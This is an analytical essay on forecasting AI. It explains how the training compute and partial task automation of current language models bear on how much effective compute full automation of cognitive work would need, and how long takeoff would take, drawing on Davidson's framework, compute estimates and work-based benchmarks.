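# What partial task automation by current language models implies about the compute needed for full automation

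## Training compute, task automation and the two quantities to be estimated

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Language models have become more capable as developers have trained them with more compute and better algorithms, and forecasters have tried to estimate how much compute would be enough to train an AI that could do every kind of cognitive work. For a long time they had little evidence except analogies with brains and trends in much weaker models. Now they can also draw on language models that companies have trained with roughly 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, which already do some of the work of programmers, analysts and other knowledge workers.

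Current language models can do only part of the work they have been tested on. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the regular work of their own employer, the research group Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the verdict on whether AI could automate the organisation as "not yet". The Remote Labor Index is a harder test, with 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in all. Human evaluators compare each AI result with what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good. The Decoder reported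 in July 2026 that the best agent had reached 16.1%, up from 2.5% for the best one when the index began. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that even high scores on this index and two similar benchmarks would not imply that AI could take over a digital profession from end to end, because the tasks are too self-contained.

Language models of known size can do some paid cognitive work but not the rest. This may be very weak evidence about how much more compute the rest needs, since a pocket calculator also does part of an accountant's work and nobody infers from it that the remainder is close. Still, a forecaster who thought in 2020 that useful office work would need many orders of magnitude more compute than the models of the day has surely learned something. To say how much, we need a scale that covers both models and tasks, and some exact terms.

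### The terms

A training run on ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^14 operations a second performs about 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is at the bottom of the range above. Because training compute grows by multiplication, forecasters measure it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A run of 10^27 FLOP is two OOMs larger than a run of 10^25. Four OOMs are a factor of 10,000, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2.

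*Effective compute* accounts for better algorithms, which get more out of each operation. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, which is 2022 here unless a source uses another. For example, a run of 10^26 FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2022 uses 10^27 effective FLOP, because a developer with 2022 algorithms would have needed 10^27 FLOP to train an equally capable model. Changing the base year shifts every figure by the same number of OOMs, so the gaps between them in OOMs stay the same.

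Most of the terms for work used here come from Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. A cognitive task is any work that the brain does or that a person could in principle do remotely. This includes nearly all office work and much of a plumber's work, such as diagnosing a faulty pipe and choosing what to try next.

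The *automation share* is the fraction of such tasks that a model could readily do, with each task weighted by its economic value before AI. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* defines a task's weight as the share of all 2020 earnings that people earned while doing it. For example, in an economy of two people who each work 40 hours a week, a clerk might earn $40 an hour and spend ten hours a week drafting letters, while a lawyer earns $100 an hour and spends five. A model that can only draft letters would cover $900 of the $5,600 weekly wage bill, an automation share of 16%, although drafting takes up 19% of the hours. The weights have to come from a year before AI did much, because the total pay people receive for a task tends to fall once machines do it. Using current weights could therefore greatly understate how much a model has automated.

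AI can *readily automate* a task if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would pay for themselves and would take an organisation no more than a year if it made them a priority. Suppose a model could sort an insurer's claims once engineers had spent four months connecting it to the firm's records. If the savings would cover the cost, the task already counts, even if no insurer has started the work. It wouldn't count if the connection would take three years. Because the definition doesn't depend on adoption, surveys of AI use may give figures well below what the models could readily do. In a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults, for example, Epoch AI found that one in five workers delegate work to AI.

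Davidson also distinguishes between having AI that can perform a task and having enough chips to run the copies needed to replace everyone now doing it. Training compute determines only whether AI can perform the task. In the 2023 study's simulations, the supply of chips for running AI is rarely a bottleneck, so the discussion below mostly omits the distinction. But the *Takeoff speeds report* adds that this does not hold when the compute needed to train a fully capable AI is low, since the world might then train such an AI before it had enough chips to run it widely. This exception matters more if evidence from current models lowers the estimate of the training compute needed.

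The *full-automation requirement* is the effective compute needed to train an AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 10^30. (Davidson's median was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.) Suppose also that today's best model was trained with 10^27 of effective compute, and that a model trained with 10^26 could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. The *remaining gap* is the distance from the best current model to the requirement, which is three OOMs in this example. The *automation gap* is the distance from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can readily do all of them, which is four OOMs.

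Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. One or two isolated successes, such as driving, could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. World output is about $100 trillion a year and labour receives about half of it, so 20% corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year of labour income.

### The compute-centric picture

The full-automation requirement is an older idea than the automation gap. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, on which Davidson built, used the computation in brains as a guide to estimate how much compute would suffice to train a transformative AI, then asked when developers could afford it. This gives a date but doesn't describe the years leading up to it. Davidson added a second compute requirement, for AI that can do 20% of the work, and asked how long developers would take to get from the lower requirement to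 the higher one. Here, "takeoff" means this interval. Other writers use the word for the later passage from human-level AI to superintelligence.

The two marks rest on a simple view of how AI improves. Capability rises with effective compute, whether the increase comes from more chips or from better algorithms. On this view, some amount of compute, possibly an astronomical one, would have been enough to train a fully capable AI with the methods of 2020, provided that experts had two to five years to experiment with it and design the run. Algorithmic progress since then has only reduced the compute required. Davidson borrows the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of AI capability as water rising over a landscape of tasks. Arithmetic and chess were on low ground that flooded long ago, while art and science are on high ground. If the area of each region is proportional to the wages that people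 earn there, the automation share is the fraction of the land under water.

The same thing can be put in symbols. Give each task *i* a weight *w_i*, its share of wages, and a threshold *r_i*, the effective compute at which a model can first readily do it. A model with effective compute *C* then has an automation share of

a(C) = the sum of *w_i* over all tasks with *r_i* ≤ *C*.

The full-automation requirement *R* is the largest of the thresholds. Current models give one point somewhere near the lower end of this curve, and *R* is where the curve reaches 100%. Estimating *R* therefore requires extrapolation, and the answer depends on the shape of the unobserved part of the curve. It also depends on how literally one takes the word "all", because a task that accounts for a thousandth of all wages could by itself put *R* several orders of magnitude above the compute needed to automate every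 other task.

### From gaps to years

If *g* is the number of OOMs by which the effective compute of the largest training run grows each year, two identities turn the gaps into lengths of time:

years to arrival = remaining gap / OOMs gained per year, or T_arrival = log₁₀(R / C) / g

years of takeoff = automation gap / OOMs gained per year, or T_takeoff = log₁₀(R / R₂₀) / g

*C* is the effective compute of the best current model, and *R₂₀* is the effective compute at which the automation share reaches 20%. *Arrival* is the date when a model first meets the full-automation requirement.

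With the invented numbers and growth of one OOM a year, arrival is three years away and takeoff lasts four years, so takeoff began a year ago. The best model, at 10^27, is already one OOM past the 20% mark, and the definition of "readily" doesn't require anyone to have noticed. If the best model were at 10^25, arrival would be five years away and takeoff would start next year. While current models fall short of 20%, the automation gap must be smaller than the remaining gap, so a low requirement means a short takeoff unless growth is slow. This constraint no longer applies once models pass 20%.

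One OOM a year is a realistic round number for growth in effective compute. Slides that accompany the study, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, put growth over the preceding decade at about that rate, with about 0.5 OOMs a year from higher spending, 0.1 from cheaper computing and 0.4 from better algorithms. These rates add because effective compute is the product of dollars spent, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. Economists usually state such growth as a continuous percentage rate, and dividing that rate by the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3, converts it to OOMs a year. In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows at 30% a year while FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each grow at 40%. The total is 110%, or 0.48 OOMs a year, and at that rate a gap of six OOMs takes about 13 years to cross.

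The rate won't stay constant, so *g* in the identities must be the average over the period in question. Shortages of money or chips can slow growth, and AI that does part of the research can speed it up. For an automation gap of four OOMs, Davidson's simple calculation without any help from AI gives an average of 0.5 OOMs a year and a takeoff of eight years. Simulating human investment more carefully, with more of the bottlenecks included, lengthens the takeoff to about 12 years, and letting AI contribute to research and economic growth cuts it to about five. When the simulation draws its inputs at random from their plausible ranges, the median takeoff is about three years, partly because the median gap in those draws is smaller, at 3.3 OOMs.

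Uncertainty about the gap matters at least as much. Davidson's best guess is four OOMs, with a range from about one to about eight, and the study itself describes the evidence as weak. In the slides, the fast case combines a gap of one OOM with growth of two OOMs a year, which gives a takeoff of six months. The slow case combines a gap of eight OOMs with growth of half an OOM a year, which gives 16 years. Each takeoff time is just the gap divided by the growth rate, so nearly all the difficulty is in estimating those two quantities.

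Planners need both results. The arrival date determines how long governments and laboratories have to finish the work that must be done before AI can do everything. The length of takeoff determines how much of that time they will have with systems that are capable enough to give clear warnings and similar enough to later systems for their dangers to be worth studying. A short takeoff also leaves less time for the technology to spread, which makes power more likely to be concentrated in a few hands.

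### One scale for all tasks

All of this assumes that every cognitive task can be ranked by a single threshold, the effective compute a model needs to do it. If so, a model that can do one task can also do every task with a lower threshold, and two models with equal effective compute can do the same tasks.

Training compute alone does not determine which tasks a model can do. The *Takeoff speeds report* compares AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, with GPT-1, an early language model of about the same size. Training AlphaStar took roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP and training GPT-1 about 10^19. The report uses this comparison to show that some kinds of training require far more compute than others, but AlphaStar also could not write a sentence, despite using 20,000 times as much compute. What a model learns depends on what its developers train it on, and the report lists the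 omission of data and training environments as a limitation of its framework. Compute used after training also affects performance. OpenAI had a model generate 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and then picked the best, which improved results as much as using a model 30 times larger.

A weaker form of the assumption is easier to believe. Leading developers all improve data, algorithms and thinking time together, so among their broadly trained models, effective compute may track overall ability well enough to be useful, even if individual tasks are somewhat out of order. This could still fail if the remaining tasks need a kind of training that developers have hardly begun, because the thresholds of tasks already automated would then be weak evidence about the thresholds of the rest. A partial check is to estimate the compute requirement separately from the automation share, the length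 of tasks that models can complete and how much models speed up people's work. If one scale orders all tasks, the three estimates should roughly agree.

The estimate starts with the training compute used by current models and the share of work they can do. That share gives a first figure for the compute needed for full automation. Task lengths and worker speed-ups give two more, and a laboratory's overall pace of progress adds evidence about how much AI is already speeding up its own development. The next steps are to estimate the remaining gap and then to revise beliefs about the arrival of full automation and about takeoff together. The record of earlier updates of this kind then helps to decide how much to trust the result.

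## Placing current models on the compute scale

When a developer discloses how large a model is and how much text it learned from, anyone can estimate its training compute:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. *D* is the number of tokens, the fragments of words into which developers cut the training text. The six comes from counting operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training program works out how to correct it. Meta disclosed both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

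6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same total in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which contain many blocks of parameters and use only a few for each token. For these models *N* should be the number of active parameters, as in the compute estimates for open models in *UberWeb* (2026). Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses that the leading model of 2026 has about 10 trillion parameters, 1.3 trillion of them active, and that its developer used 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to pretrain it (train it to predict text). Those figures imply about 170 trillion tokens, 11 times as many as for Llama. With the same number of tokens, using the total parameter count would give 10^28 FLOP, nearly eight times as much.

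### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

Most leading developers keep the details of their training runs secret, so Epoch AI estimates compute from the number of chips and the length of the run or, failing that, from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch's resulting list, from mid-2025, gives 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3, and 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch labels the Claude figure speculative.

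The largest known training run of 2025 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest to date in September 2026. The figure is uncertain because Epoch AI derived it largely from xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI says are often vague.

Only indirect estimates exist for 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Seventeen months of growth at that rate after Grok 4's release in July 2025 would give about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, roughly four times Nesov's guess. Data centre capacity sets a limit of about the same size. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected the Colossus 2 site in Memphis to be able to do more than twice that many runs a month by the end of 2026. At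 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP per run, the whole site could then do at least 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. One model is unlikely to get the whole site, though, since SpaceX was training Grok 5 there in May 2026 while also renting capacity to Anthropic, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026).

Spending gives a rough check on the fivefold trend. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts annual growth in compute spending at 4x for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI, and each year a dollar spent on chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance as the year before. Together these figures imply that the compute the two companies can afford grows 4.5x to 6x a year, although much of it goes to serving customers. A range of 1 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest run of 2026 therefore seems reasonable, with the lower half more likely.

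### How fast algorithms improve

Physical FLOP alone would rank some models wrongly. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Converting to effective compute corrects for this in principle, but it requires an estimate of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, and such estimates differ greatly.

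The usual estimate of algorithmic progress is about 3x a year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude (OOMs). It comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers pretraining but not anything developers do to a model afterwards. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it with two similar figures, a guess of about 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a 3x estimate from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The agreement is weaker than it looks, because *The Price of Progress* measures how much cheaper models have become to run, which can change at a different rate from the cost of training them.

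Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into a single capability scale, and its main method gives 6x a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gives the highest estimate. It takes a level of capability, finds each model that reached it with less compute than any before, and measures how quickly that minimum fell. Averaging the slopes for several levels gave 1.76 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, or about 60x. A commenter on the forum version thought this was too high, but that 3x was too low.

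Fitting lines to so few models can give badly wrong estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Taken at face value, that is a fivefold gain in compute efficiency in a month, or a factor of 240 million a year. Anson Ho gives this example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review of the evidence. Ho's best guess, which includes progress in later stages of training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

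One reason to stay below the highest figures here is that they measure how little compute a developer needs to reproduce a capability that some model already has. One way to do so is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. But as Ho points out, distillation does not let a developer reach a higher capability than before with the same compute. The remaining gap to full automation is measured from the best current model, so only gains that also help the best model should count.

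### The late-2026 figure

If training compute grows by a factor *p* each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor *a*, effective compute after *t* years is

C(t) = C(0) × (p × a)^t

A 2025 recalculation of Davidson's model put the best models of late 2024 at about 10^27 effective FLOP. This is plausible because it falls between two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and came out about two years after the 2022 baseline. Two years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year would raise that figure to 3.4 × 10^26 effective FLOP, and 10x a year would raise it to 3.8 × 10^27.

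If training compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 12x a year. After two years, the best models would go from 10^27 to 10^27 × 12² = 1.4 × 10^29, or roughly 10^29. Other rates give the following results.

| Training compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Combined, per year | OOMs gained in two years | Late-2026 effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
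| 4x | 2x | 8x | 1.8 | 6 × 10^28 |
| 4x | 3x | 12x | 2.2 | 1.4 × 10^29 |
| 5x | 3x | 15x | 2.4 | 2 × 10^29 |
| 5x | 10x | 50x | 3.4 | 2.5 × 10^30 |
| 6x | 50x | 300x | 5.0 | 9 × 10^31 |

The estimate changes by about 3.2 OOMs from the first row to the last, and the algorithmic rate accounts for 2.8 of them. Better information about the size of training runs would therefore narrow the estimate much less than better information about algorithms.

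A second method skips the 2024 figure and starts from Nesov's guess of 1.3 × 10^27 for 2026. Four years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year multiplies this by 81, which again gives about 10^29. At 10x a year, this method gives about 10^31, well above the 2.5 × 10^30 in the table, because the faster rate now applies to 2022–2024 as well. Whether this matters depends on where the full-automation requirement comes from. A forecaster who infers the requirement from what the late-2024 models could do can ignore an error in the 10^27 figure for those models, since it shifts the requirement and today's models by the same number of OOMs. If the requirement comes from elsewhere, such as estimates of the brain's computation, the error shifts only today's models and so changes their estimated distance from full automation.

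### Which way the errors push the remaining gap

The formula with *N* and *D* leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning now takes up part of the training budget, so omitting it places current models too low on the compute scale and makes the remaining gap look too wide. Developers publish very little about how much compute it uses. A model can also improve through it while total training compute falls. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes GPT-5's smaller training budget, compared with GPT-4.5's, to OpenAI's decision to scale up this later stage of training on a smaller model. However, if the first large gains came from expanding a tiny budget, the next ones will require far more compute, and projections that use a growth rate fitted to 2024–2026 will put full automation too early.

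Compute spent when a model runs is easily confused with training compute because both raise benchmark scores. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^27 effective FLOP and lets it reason at length before it answers, which helps as much as 30 times more training compute would. A forecaster who infers training compute from the scores will estimate 3 × 10^28 effective FLOP and underestimate the remaining gap to full automation by 1.5 orders of magnitude. For this reason, Epoch AI doesn't use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models.

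Counting only training compute avoids that mistake but can produce another. Run-time compute lets the model do tasks that its training alone would not have covered, so a requirement estimated from those tasks will be too low unless later models can raise their run-time budgets by similar factors. Perhaps they can for a while, since Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year. If developers can keep substituting run-time compute for training, full automation will need less training, and a gap measured at a fixed run-time budget will be too wide. Comparing models at equal run-time spending per task is safest. The training figure should exclude gains in running efficiency, such as the 3x in *The Price of Progress*.

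Some efficiency gains help only with certain skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures of capability. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of the measures, but those three draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The fourth, an index of machine-learning puzzles that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although its data from before reasoning models covered only about a year. Rates measured on code and mathematics will therefore place models too high on the compute scale for other work. Full automation depends on the hardest tasks, so this error makes the remaining gap look too small, possibly by a lot.

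Other gains appear only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with individual innovations removed to measure how much compute each one had saved. Together, the innovations they tested saved less than a factor of ten. In their extrapolation, 88% of the historical gain, measured in orders of magnitude, came from two changes whose benefit grows with compute. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to Transformers, which nearly all language models now use. The other was the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between parameters and data.

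The scale starts in 2022, when developers were already using Transformers, and the Chinchilla rule dates from that year. A rate that owes much to these two changes therefore overstates progress since then, which also places current models too high and makes the gap look too small. Gundlach and colleagues point out that progress can look exponential relative to one baseline algorithm and be zero relative to another. Their evidence is limited, since the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP and the extrapolation runs to 10^23, still thousands of times below today's largest runs. They also did not test better training data or reinforcement learning, which may be where most recent progress came from.

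Secrecy mainly makes estimates of current models' compute noisier. Thompson reports that Bojie Li of Pine AI tried to infer the size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from how many obscure facts it can reproduce. Li estimated 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion, so the uncertainty in size alone is almost a full OOM. Secrecy can also make the gap look too wide, because a list of known runs can miss the largest one. Unreleased models have the same effect. If effective compute grows 12x a year, a model six months ahead of the public ones has 3.5 times their effective compute, or about half an OOM more. The same lead represents even more effective compute if progress has sped up, as Anthropic's own measurements suggest.

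### The range to carry forward

A reasonable estimate for the best models of late 2026 is 10^29 effective FLOP, with a range from 3 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^30. The bottom is the slowest row of the table, halved to allow for gains that do not reach most kinds of work. The top is about what algorithmic progress of 10x a year would produce. The range excludes the last row of the table because that row requires the upper end of Ho's interval to hold for two years running, and for the best models as well as for cheaper imitations of them. The range assumes 10^27 effective FLOP for the late-2024 models. If it is compared with a compute requirement that doesn't depend on those models, the top should be 10^31.

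In the arrival formula, the remaining gap and the rate at which it closes must be based on the same growth rates. For an illustrative requirement of 10^32, growth of 12x a year leaves a gap of 2.8 OOMs that closes at 1.08 OOMs a year, which takes 2.6 years. At 50x a year, the gap is 1.6 OOMs and closes at 1.7 OOMs a year, which takes about 11 months. Dividing the 12x gap by the 50x closing rate gives 1.7 years, which neither set of assumptions supports.

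## Measuring what share of work current models can do

To place current models on the automation curve, a forecaster needs to know both their effective compute and the share of work they can do. Figures from 2026 that appear to measure this share range from 3% to more than 80%, and both extremes are for Anthropic's Claude models. Most of that range comes from people counting different things.

### The choices behind the number

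Davidson counts all cognitive work, but most test designers count only work a person can do remotely at a computer, and some forecasters consider only AI research. The measured share also depends on how finely the work is divided. Economists often take their tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of about 1,000 jobs, but Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) criticises its entries as far too broad for tracking AI research. One entry is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". No model can do everything this covers, so the whole entry would count as undone. If it were split into twenty parts, the parts a model can do would count as done.

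Tasks can be weighted by hours or wages, from before or after AI. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, calls the fraction of work that AIs do a "relatively useless" measure because AI changes which work a company takes on. In Anthropic's December 2025 study of its own engineers, for example, 27% of the tasks they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done, according to Interview Query's *Inside Anthropic*. Weighting by pay from before AI gives these tasks no weight, because nobody was paid to do them then. Interview Query's headline makes a different claim, "27% of Work Now Done by AI".

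People also use different standards for success, from meeting some of the requirements to saving money after someone has checked the result. And what a model could do may be very different from what people use it for. The hypothetical example of a market analyst who works 40 hours a week with the help of one model shows how much these choices matter.

| Task | Hours a week before AI | Model's unaided work good enough? | Analyst uses the model? |
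|---|---|---|---|
| Answer routine emails | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Clean data | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Draw standard charts | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise new regulations | 4 | No | Yes |
| Forecast prices | 8 | No | Yes |
| Write the client report | 7 | No | Yes |
| Interview suppliers | 5 | No | No |
| Present results to clients | 4 | No | No |
| Choose what to study next | 4 | No | No |
| Train junior staff | 4 | No | No |

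The analyst uses the model for six of the ten tasks, so a survey of use puts the share at 60%. The model's own work is good enough on three of the ten, so a test that counts every task equally gives 30%. Those three tasks take four of the 40 hours, so weighting by hours gives 10%. Weighting by pay also gives 10%, because the analyst earns the same hourly wage for every task.

Other choices would change the measured share. A test designer who leaves out the last four tasks, because they are hard to write down as a brief with files attached, will find that the model passes three of the remaining six, or 50%. If the firm hands over the three easy tasks and the analyst spends an hour a week checking the results, those tasks take one hour of a 37-hour week. Weighting tasks by the hours they take after AI is adopted then gives a share of about 3%. If six months of engineering would make the price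 forecast good enough and pay for itself, the forecast already counts as something the model can readily automate, and the share by hours before AI rises from 10% to 30%.

None of the measures below matches the definition of the automation share on all of these choices.

### Tests on real work

Epoch AI's test of models on its own work comes close to measuring quality properly, because the graders apply the standard they would apply to an employee. In October 2026, its researchers gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart). The top two models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues say that a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports a November test of those two newer models and four others, none of which met the employee standard.

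Eleven tasks are too few for a result of zero to be decisive. If models could do 24% of all the tasks at Epoch AI, an evaluator who picked 11 at random would still see no passes about one time in 20. The tasks were also not a random sample. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. With that task included, the count would be roughly one in twelve. If evaluators drop each task once a model masters it, the measured share will stay near zero however much work AI takes over.

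The Remote Labor Index is larger, with 240 projects that cover 23 freelance fields and more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The average project took a person at least 25 hours and cost about $600. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety reported that Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects (The Decoder reported 16.1%). The next best model, Opus 4.8, did so on 8.3%. To get the most out of each model, the evaluators gave it up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised its drafts. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the best rate in late 2026 is probably higher.

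OpenAI's GDPval has a similar pass mark, but models score much higher on it. Its tasks come from professionals in 44 occupations, and other professionals compare the AI's work with a human's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, the best model won or tied just under half of the comparisons, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval tasks are mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides, and the model gets the necessary files with the request. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects are longer and often need 3D modelling, animation or sound. Brand and Burnham point out that even these projects are more self-contained than most jobs.

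### What people use the models for

Developers can also see what people ask their models to do. In the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic found more than 3,000 work tasks in conversations on Claude.ai. The ten most common accounted for 24% of the conversations, and most of the frequent tasks involved coding. According to The Decoder, Anthropic classifies a conversation as "augmentation" if the user works on the task with Claude, asks for explanations or seeks feedback, and as "automation" if the user hands over the whole task with little back-and-forth. Augmentation made up just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, while automation dominated among customers who connect their own software to Claude.

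These percentages are shares of AI use, not of work. If the only people who used Claude were translators who delegated everything, automation would be 100% of use but a tiny fraction of the economy. The number of different tasks people use AI for doesn't measure the share of work either, because a task can be counted after a single conversation. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* cites the organisation's own polling, which suggests that most people who use AI for work still use it for only part of a task. Use also varies for reasons other than ability. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions partly to find out why scientists use Claude more for some tasks than for others.

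### Anthropic's chart of its own research

The best public figure for AI research is Anthropic's measure of how much of its own research and development AI performs, which is included in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Campbell (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, that the share was about a quarter.

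"Leads" is level 4 on a scale from Epoch AI's list of more than 60 research tasks. At level 0, people don't use AI for the task. At level 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person directs most of the work, and at level 3 it does large pieces under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. It works with little or no human involvement only at level 5. Epoch AI made its own ratings on this scale and calls them quite subjective.

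The 26% is far below another figure from Anthropic, whose *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. But writing code is only one of many activities. *When AI builds itself* also describes how employees progress from fixing a fault that someone else has specified, to designing their own approach to a goal, to deciding which problems deserve attention. The amount of code is also a poor measure of value. One guess, in a post on the Redwood Research blog, is that engineers with AI writing 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code that is worth very little.

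Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure how automated AI research has become.

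### Why the figures disagree

Tasks that are easy to specify are over-represented in tests, and models do best on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an AI can operate a computer. But the same model is one of the two leading models whose work at Epoch AI always needed revision. Scores also fall as tasks get harder within a single test. On Agents' Last Exam, the overall pass rate was 26.2%, but the average on the hardest tier was 2.6%, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. One attempt to overcome this difficulty used $630 of computing and still had a success rate of only 2.9%.

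Partial credit can make a model look much closer to automation than it is. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each with probability *q*, independently of the others. It then meets all ten with probability

*q*^10

If a task has ten independent requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, it completes about 1% of tasks. It needs 93% per requirement to complete half of them, and at 99% it completes 90%. Failures usually cluster in the harder tasks, so real completion rates are higher than this for a given average, but still far below the per-requirement rate. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 had the best score on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, and fully solved only 3% of tasks. In Surge AI's *HANDBOOK.md Agents*, the best model met at least 95% of the requirements in 10.8% of its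 attempts at a set of 50 tax assignments. Completion rates can stay low for a long time and then climb quickly as per-requirement rates improve, so a low rate today is weak evidence that automating the remaining tasks is far off.

Checking costs money as well. If *H* is the cost of having a person do a task, *m* the cost of running the model, *k* the cost of checking its result and *p* the chance that the result is good enough, then trying the model first saves money only when

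*m* + *k* + (1 − *p*) × *H* < *H*, or *p* > (*m* + *k*) / *H*

This assumes that the checker catches every failure and that a failed attempt is worth nothing. If a task takes $200 of a person's time, the model costs $30 to run and the check costs $50, the model has to succeed more than 40% of the time to save money. If the check costs $100, the threshold rises to 65%. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 a budget of up to $150 per project, a quarter of the average price. A client who sent it every project and used the full budget each time would need a success rate above 25% to cover the cost of computing alone.

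So a model that succeeds on 15.8% of projects can take over 15.8% of the work only if clients can tell beforehand which projects it will get right. One model might always succeed on a sixth of project types, while another might succeed one time in six on every type. Their scores would be equal, but a firm could hand over a sixth of its projects to the first model and perhaps none to the second.

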